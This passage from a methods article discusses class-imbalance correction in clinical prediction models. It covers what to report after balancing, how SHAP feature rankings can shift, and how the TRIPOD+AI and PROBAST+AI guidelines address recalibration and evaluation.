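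Boulanger's own intensive care model shows one source of such differences. Its AUROC was 0.816, and the 29 columns that recorded only how staff had documented and managed each patient reached 0.767 alone. Documentation habits vary between hospitals, so a pooled model can learn patterns that will not transfer. Training on all hospitals but one, testing on the one left out, and repeating this for each hospital would expose the problem. Boulanger suggests recalibrating at each site as a lighter alternative to federated training.

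### What to report after balancing

A modeller who still chooses to balance should give readers enough information to undo it and to judge whether it helped:

- the original event fraction, the ratio after balancing, and the numbers of real and artificial patients
- the method and its settings, including how it handled units and categories
- the results of the same algorithm without balancing, on the same test patients
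- the recalibration method, and the number of events in the unaltered data used for it
- feature rankings with and without balancing

The rankings are comparable only if both models use the same background data, preferably real patients in their natural proportions, and if SHAP explains the log-odds. Refitting the unbalanced model on several random resamples of the real patients also helps. If the ranking changes as much between those refits as after balancing, the modeller cannot attribute the change to balancing, and the ranking is too unstable to present as a list of the most important features. K-IPO protects only the ranking in the data, so this comparison is still needed to check the ranking in the fitted model.

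The *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024), a 27-item checklist for reporting prediction models, covers part of this list. Under item 13, researchers who used class imbalance methods should "state why and how this was done" and describe any recalibration that followed. Other items cover the sample size, the choice of threshold, and the number of participants and events in each analysis. Collins and colleagues stress that the checklist concerns reporting and does not prescribe how to build a model. Researchers could therefore satisfy item 13 by stating that they used SMOTE and never recalibrated.

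Moons, Damen and colleagues (2025), in *PROBAST+AI*, provide a tool for judging the quality of such studies. The 2019 version did not deal with class imbalance, and they describe the methods for correcting it as "often wrongly used". Two of the new tool's 34 questions address them:

| Part of the study | Question for studies that used methods to address class imbalance |
|---|---|
| Development | "was the model or the model predictions recalibrated?" |
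| Evaluation | "was the evaluation done in a dataset without correction for imbalance?" |

Separate questions cover leakage, overfitting, and whether the evaluation included calibration, discrimination and net benefit. Neither guideline has an item on feature rankings, so a study can meet both and still publish a ranking that balancing has changed.

Not all reviewers have adopted the new tool. *Machine Learning Prediction Models for Preeclampsia*, a 2026 review, used the 2019 version, partly to stay comparable with earlier reviews. The reviewers also explained that many of the studies did not report leakage safeguards, calibration or thresholds, so the new questions would mostly have measured missing information. *Adherence to TRIPOD+AI guideline* (2026) provides a way to score how completely studies report such details, which should make it possible to track whether reporting improves.

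Moons and colleagues also propose that regulators use PROBAST+AI when a company submits a prediction model for approval as a medical device. The two questions on class imbalance would then apply to commercial products as well as published research.
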